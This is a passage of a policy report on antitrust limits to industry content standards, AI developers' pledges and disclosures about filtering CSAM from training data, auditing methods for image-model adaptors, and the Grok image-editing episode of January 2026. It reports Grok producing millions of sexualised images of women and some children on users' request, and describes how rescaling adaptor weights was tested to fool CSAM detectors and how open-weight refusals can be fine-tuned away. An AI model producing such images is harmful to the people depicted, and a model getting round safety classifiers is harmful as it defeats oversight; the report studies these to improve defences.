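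A court can infer an unlawful agreement from how companies behave, even without a signed contract. The floor is better evidence of an agreement than the suitability levels, because those leave the choice to each advertiser. X's lawyers say the alleged conspirators "occasionally said the quiet part out loud", according to MediaPost's *In Space No One Can Hear You Boycott*.

The defenders reply that the standard was voluntary and that each advertiser chose for itself. X's own exhibits partly support this. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a commentary hostile to X, quotes an email in which Rakowitz, GARM's leader, told an advertiser that such decisions were "completely within the sphere of each member". In another, he suggested that an advertiser ask Twitter about its progress on brand safety and decide for itself. These emails help the defence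 but are not conclusive, since an organiser could write them to create a favourable record.

A stronger reply is that the floor doesn't call for the boycott X alleges. It concerns advertisements beside particular content, so a company could follow it fully and still advertise on X. Twitter was a founding member of GARM, and X rejoined before suing, according to MediaPost's *House Judiciary Report Alleges GARM Colluded With Foreign Governments*. To prove a boycott, X would need evidence that members agreed to leave the platform, not just that they shared definitions. Many left within two months, which is consistent with an agreement, but also with many companies reacting separately to the change of owner.

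The premise that GARM's standards cover lawful speech is largely true. Its categories include hate speech, misinformation and debated social issues, and US law protects much of that material. *How GARM's Advertising Cartel Helped Corporations Collude with Foreign Governments* (2025), a second report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, went further. It reports that Rakowitz had said silencing Donald Trump was his "main thing". This is much stronger evidence about one organiser's motives than about what Mars or Lego agreed to.

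Defenders of joint advertising standards answer that declining to fund speech doesn't suppress it, and that advertisers have free-speech rights too. They can add that antitrust law protects competition, so a speaker's loss of revenue doesn't by itself show a violation. The Department of Justice takes a broader view of competition, arguing in a separate case about news organisations that the Sherman Act protects "competition in information quality", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets* (2025). On that view, an agreement that leaves people with less varied information could harm competition even if nobody pays a higher price.

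The weakest part of the argument is the inference from shared definitions to an agreement to stop advertising on X. But GARM closed before a court had tested the argument, so its members' chances of winning made no difference to its survival. A body with a small budget has to consider how much a lawsuit would cost as well as how likely it is to lose.

### Features that raise or lower the risk

Boyle's ruling and the Omnicom order, read with the general law on boycotts, suggest which features of an industry standard are riskier for the companies involved, though neither sets out a test for such standards.

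| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Published categories that each company may adapt or ignore | A floor that every member promises to apply |
| Blocklists | Each company compiles its own | Members share a list of named publishers |
| Monitoring | Each company checks its own placements | Members report to one another on whom they still fund |
| Penalties | None | Members punish a company that keeps buying |

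Shared definitions describe content without determining which businesses lose money, but a shared blocklist names those businesses, so a company on it can point to the document that cost it revenue. Monitoring suggests an agreement because companies that decide independently have little reason to check one another's decisions. Penalties are the most dangerous feature because a member that faces expulsion for buying from a publisher no longer chooses freely. However, lists, monitoring and penalties are also what make companies follow a standard.

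AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose five companies that together sell 80% of the world's AI models agree to leave the same virology papers out of their pretraining data to make it harder for anyone to build a biological weapon.

A publisher that sells licences for such papers would lose five large customers at once and could complain much as X did. But the agreement might be riskier than GARM's standard because it would also affect the developers' own customers. AI developers compete on their models' subject knowledge, whereas Mars and Nestlé don't compete on where their advertisements appear. Under the agreement, a vaccine laboratory could no longer switch to a rival developer whose model was better at virology. Boyle framed the underlying question as whether consumers had been harmed, and the laboratory would be the consumer in this case.

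Good intentions may not be a defence. In *Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision that Yun also cites, an association's ethics code banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. The developers would do better to argue that their agreement improved competition, for example by giving customers a filtered product they could trust, but they would need evidence that it did.

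The risk under competition law would depend heavily on the details of the agreement. It would be fairly low if the five companies published a common definition of dangerous virology text, and each then trained its own classifier and chose its own threshold. A shared list naming the publisher's journals would raise the risk. So would reporting the contents of their datasets to one another, which would also reveal commercial secrets, though an independent auditor could check each company's data without sharing it with the others. The riskiest agreement would cut a developer off from a shared resource, such as a joint supply of computing power, if it trained on the papers anyway.

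Sharing hashes of known CSAM raises much less concern, because there is no lawful trade in those images to restrain. Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk for a virology filter by requiring it, since each developer would then be obeying a statute and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

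## Pledges, disclosure and outside checks

Competition law limits what AI developers may agree with one another, but each can still make a public promise about its own training data, and many did in 2024. To check such a promise, an outsider has to find out whether the developer ran a filter and how much of the unwanted material it caught. Developers often announce that they filter but rarely publish evidence of how well their filters work.

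### The promises of 2024

On 23 April 2024, ten companies adopted the "Safety by Design" principles drawn up by Thorn and All Tech Is Human. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined later that year.

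Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report, set out the duties on training data. Each company undertakes to:

- avoid or mitigate data with a known risk of containing CSAM or child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), a wider term that can include non-nude pictures of children in sexualised poses
- detect and remove both kinds of material, and report confirmed CSAM to the authorities
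- address the risk of having pictures of children alongside adult sexual content in data for image, video and audio generators

The duty to remove CSAM is fairly definite, but the duty about lawful pictures is looser because a company could "address" the risk by filtering prompts without changing the training data. Meta (2024) also qualified its commitment, adopting the principles "to be applied as appropriate".

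The White House (2024) announced another set of voluntary commitments on 12 September 2024. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their datasets responsibly and safeguard them from image-based sexual abuse, which covers CSAM and intimate pictures of adults made or shared without consent. All of them except Common Crawl also promised to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Under that wording, a company could keep every nude image and argue that its model's purpose required them. Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn* notes that breaking the promises carries no consequences, and that Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta did not sign.

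### What the companies report

The Safety by Design companies also agreed to publish their progress. For the year to April 2025, several answered a survey from Thorn. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred Thorn to reports of their own instead. The survey answers on training data vary a great deal:

| Company | What it reports doing | Results it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Setting up matching against lists of known CSAM; has begun filtering crawled images for sexual content | None |
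| Google | Matches known images and runs child-safety classifiers at several stages | "A number of instances" of CSAM found in 2025 |
| Meta | Filters all data except sets that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms it trusts to screen for CSAM | None |
| Metaphysic | Staff review every item; software separates children from sexual content | All datasets audited, no CSAM found |
| Mistral AI | Classifiers remove all nudity; some websites excluded | All datasets audited |
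| OpenAI | Takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content | None |

Thorn did not verify any of this. It looked for gaps only when a company agreed, by comparing the company's promises with the company's own account. It found no gap on training data for Civitai and Invoke, but neither company trains models, so they had no training data to filter.

Mistral's figure of 100% shows why outsiders should ask what a percentage measures. Portnoff and Simpson explain that the figure refers to Mistral's general filter for sexual content. Such a filter can miss abuse images that are of low quality or show no nudity. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the initiative's first year, therefore recommends specialised detection tools. Thorn supplies one of these tools, so it has an interest in the advice, but a nudity filter cannot detect images that contain no nudity.

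Meta's exemption for trusted platforms has a different weakness. One criterion is whether a platform publicly states that it screens for CSAM, so Meta's assurance depends partly on other companies' claims about their own screening.

Civitai and Metaphysic reported in October 2024 that they had made no further progress since July, according to Thorn (2025). Those two companies and Invoke were then reporting every quarter, but Thorn has since moved every company to annual reports.

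### A million reports, 4,376 confirmed

Amazon published something rarer, an error rate. In 2025 it scanned billions of publicly available items for its training data, removed 1,098,047 that looked like CSAM and reported them to the US hotline NCMEC. When people later reviewed the items, they confirmed 4,376, according to Amazon's transparency report for that year:

precision = 4,376 / 1,098,047 = 0.4%

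Only about one flag in 251 was correct. Matching against known images normally makes few mistakes, but The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold". Real cases were also so rare that even a low error rate produced mostly false flags. If Amazon scanned two billion items, it wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800 of them.

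Filtering a million harmless pictures out of billions hardly affects a model, but reporting them to a hotline does more damage. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, called Amazon's reports "inactionable" because they did not include where the material came from. Amazon answered in January 2026 that it did not have that information. After the review, it withdrew the 1,093,671 false reports and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images.

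A July 2026 press release from WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, cites more than 1.5 million reports of "AI-generated CSAM" in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Amazon says none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. If the total includes Amazon's reports, nearly three-quarters of the reports counted concern pictures that Amazon found on the web, almost all of them harmless.

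The other companies together made only "a handful" of reports from their AI work, according to NCMEC. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had found possible CSAM. Anthropic said it searches its training data but has not reported any. A low count could mean that a company's data is clean, that its threshold is strict or that its search is poor, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Even Amazon's figures cover only the items it flagged. Nobody reviewed a sample of what its scan let through, so the share of CSAM it missed is unknown.

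### Five questions for a model's documentation

To let outsiders judge its filter, a developer would disclose what it removed, how it did so and how much it removed, along with the filter's error rate and effect on the model. Recent documentation seldom covers more than what was removed and how.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a good test because it is unusually detailed. It describes Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight language model that the US company released in November 2026. Reflection says it filtered "not safe for work" content from the training data, removed or redacted personal information, and deleted duplicates to limit memorisation. The report does not state how much explicit content the filter removed, its error rate or its measured effect. Reflection says it will add filters for individual harms in future.

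Reflection answers all five questions about its data-quality filters. It lists how many tokens each stage removed from the English-language web data, which shrank from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. A detector for blank pages in scanned documents had 98.2% precision and 96.5% recall, and wrongly removed 0.06% of good pages. Reflection also trained series of models to compare its quality classifier with a public one, and found that models trained on the public one's data needed about 35% more computing to reach the same result. It calculated that a standard set of filters would have discarded 80–88% of its technical web text.

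The gap is therefore due to developers' incentives, not a lack of skill or measuring equipment. Developers have their own reasons to measure errors in quality filtering because those errors waste expensive computing, whereas errors in safety filtering mostly harm other people.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, is even briefer. Its paragraph on training data mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but does not specify what the classifiers removed. Anthropic is more open about the model's behaviour, acknowledging "room for improvement in some areas of child safety" and reporting that it largely fixed the problems by changing the instructions its chat service gives the model.

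The table scores these disclosures, along with Amazon's and an older one from OpenAI.

| Disclosure | What | Method | How much | Error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, safety filters | Yes, in broad terms | "Automated filtering" | No | No | No |
| Reflection, quality filters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, training-data paragraph | No | In broad terms | No | No | No |
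| Amazon, CSAM scan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Precision only | No |
| OpenAI, DALL·E 2 (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 5% | No figure | Described, without figures |

OpenAI disclosed more about the filter for an image generator in 2022 than Reflection and Anthropic did about safety filters for much more powerful models in 2026. Companies can disclose more, as Moonshot did when it published test scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without its data removal, which are direct evidence of the removal's effect. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers answered nearly every question about their experimental weapons filter, but readers cannot tell from the Fable 5 paragraph whether Anthropic used that filter on the product.

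Developers can reasonably withhold a full word list or classifier as a trade secret, and publishing either could also help people evade the filter. But trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a filter's recall (the share of harmful documents it catches), since knowing that it catches 90% doesn't help anyone find the other 10%.

Testing the finished model doesn't show how much the data filter contributed to its safety. Reflection hired the security firm Gray Swan to attack Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. But Beam had also been extensively trained to refuse, and there is no comparison model trained on unfiltered data to separate the two effects. The distinction matters especially for an open-weight model, because users can fine-tune away its refusals.

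### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. Black Forest Labs declared on this form that it had used no web crawlers for FLUX 3. Providers must list their main data sources and describe in general terms how they kept illegal content out, for example with blocklists or classifiers. They don't have to report how well those measures worked or reveal trade secrets. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers since August 2026.

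Regulators can learn more than the public because the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation that covers how they filtered their data, and to hand it over on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless their models are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but even exempt providers must publish the summary.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Thorn, which contributed to the code, reports that it requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. For the most capable models, the code lists data filtering as one possible safeguard and calls for tests of dangerous abilities, in many cases by outside evaluators. Like Gray Swan's tests, these can't distinguish whether a model passed because of filtering, refusal training or both.

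California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a summary of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points and whether the data include personal information or copyrighted works. They must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. A sentence saying the company filtered the data to remove harmful material would seem to meet that last requirement.

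None of these rules requires proof that filtering works. Advertising has stronger checks, because the Media Rating Council has outside auditors examine how platforms estimate how often ads appear next to unsafe content.

An auditor with access to a filtered text dataset could measure what the filter missed, but this is laborious when harmful material is rare. If one document in 100,000 were still harmful, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen documents for a 95% chance of finding even one, according to the formula that Creţu and colleagues used for image generators. A quicker way to estimate the filter's recall would be to plant 1,000 known harmful documents before it runs and count how many survive, although planted documents may be easier to catch than real ones, as Anthropic found with its synthetic test.

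### Testing for images nobody may make

Bans on possessing and generating CSAM limit how far even a willing developer and a competent auditor can test for illegal images. US law makes no exception for research. Meta told Thorn that the ban also covers attempts, even those made to test safety systems. Reflection therefore limited its child-safety tests of Beam to text. Google reports testing images as well as text, with more than 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety, but only "to the extent legally permissible".

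The British government proposed a way around this in November 2025, in amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test legally whether a model can produce abuse images. Authorised testers could then check for abuse images directly, whereas Creţu and colleagues had to use images of children wearing glasses as a substitute. The tests might create new illegal images, so testers would need strict rules for handling them. A month later, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol written with the UK AI Security Institute. It covers every stage from training data to hosting, and Thorn hopes that standards of this kind will make outside audits possible.

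Another approach checks models without producing images. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) tested it on LoRA adaptors, small files of weight changes that anyone can add to an image model to specialise it in a style, a person or a type of content. Offenders use them to target particular children. Platforms such as Civitai host huge numbers of adaptors, and in January 2025 Thorn listed checking models before hosting them among the steps Civitai had yet to take.

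The method, called Gaussian probing, works as follows:

1. The auditor adds the adaptor to the image model it was made for.
2. Instead of a prompt, the model receives random noise, the normal starting point for generating a picture.
3. As the model processes the noise over several steps, software records the activity in its middle layers. It never turns the result into a picture.
4. The software averages these records into one signature for the adaptor.
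5. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors of known types, compares the signature with theirs.

With m samples of noise and T processing steps, the signature is

signature = (1 / (m × T)) × the sum of the recorded activity over all samples and steps

Suriyakumar and colleagues, some of whom work at Thorn, tested the method on about 1,000 ordinary and pornographic adaptors from Civitai and a much smaller number made for CSAM. Authorised organisations kept custody of the CSAM adaptors. The classifier detected every one, which the press release describes as "100 percent accuracy". The samples were small, so the last column below gives the highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n adaptors.

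| Image model | CSAM adaptors | Detected | True miss rate could be up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. The classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adaptors for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX, where security and computing constraints limited the researchers to four noise samples instead of 512. It also flagged roughly 2–4% of the pornographic adaptors, though some of these may have involved CSAM. At a 1% error rate, a platform that received 100,000 ordinary adaptors in a month would get 1,000 false alarms, and its staff could not lawfully run an adaptor to settle a doubtful case.

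The researchers also tried to fool Gaussian probing. Classifiers that use an adaptor's weights directly had relied partly on the size of the changes, because makers of pornographic adaptors tend to use larger ones. The researchers therefore rescaled every change to the same size. They measured accuracy as the probability that a random pornographic adaptor scores higher than a random ordinary one. Accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for the weight-based classifier but rose slightly for Gaussian probing, from 0.92 to 0.94.

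Weight-based methods may still catch up. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses the main directions of an adaptor's weight changes, without running the model. Rescaling the changes doesn't alter their directions, so rescaling alone should not defeat the method.

The paper's method detects whether someone trained an adaptor directly on CSAM. This is narrower than Suriyakumar's statement to the press that platforms can now test whether a model "is capable of generating CSAM". The method doesn't cover adaptors that become dangerous when combined, or a base model that has learned about children and adult sexual content from separate lawful pictures. It therefore can't show whether a developer's data filter worked. Extending it to base models would require examples already known to be able or unable to generate CSAM, and establishing which are able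 raises the original legal problem.

### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit any picture posted there with one click, using Grok, the AI assistant of his company xAI. Many people used the feature to undress women and children in photographs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates how many sexualised images Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. The organisation, a campaign group that X sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million Grok images from that period. An AI tool with an F1 score of 95% identified photorealistic sexualised images of people, and staff checked by hand that anyone counted as a child was clearly under 18.

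| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | about 3 million |
| Of these, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | about 23,000 |

Sampling error barely affects the estimate of three million images. The figure for children rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more than sampling error because it includes anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Many of the three million images would therefore be lawful if the people shown had agreed to them. The researchers did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, so they could not tell how many people had consented or how many originals were already sexualised.

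Outsiders could make this count only because Grok posted its pictures in public. The count tells us little about whether xAI had filtered its training data. A model trained without nudity could still have produced many of these images, since pictures of people in bikinis pass an ordinary nudity filter. The model also doesn't need to have learned what a person looks like if a user uploads their photograph. Removing children from the training data might make edited photographs of children less convincing, but the child's face and body would already be in the upload.

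X changed its service, which is much quicker than retraining a model. It restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on undressing people in images on 14 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one into xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The British and EU cases concern whether X assessed and reduced the risks to its users, which regulators can judge without knowing what was in the training data.

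xAI has published little about that data. When it introduced an image model called Aurora for Grok in December 2024, it said that it had trained the model on billions of examples from the internet. The company was not among the signatories of the Safety by Design principles or the White House commitments. On 29 December 2025, the first day of the period that the researchers sampled, xAI sued to block California's training-data law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.
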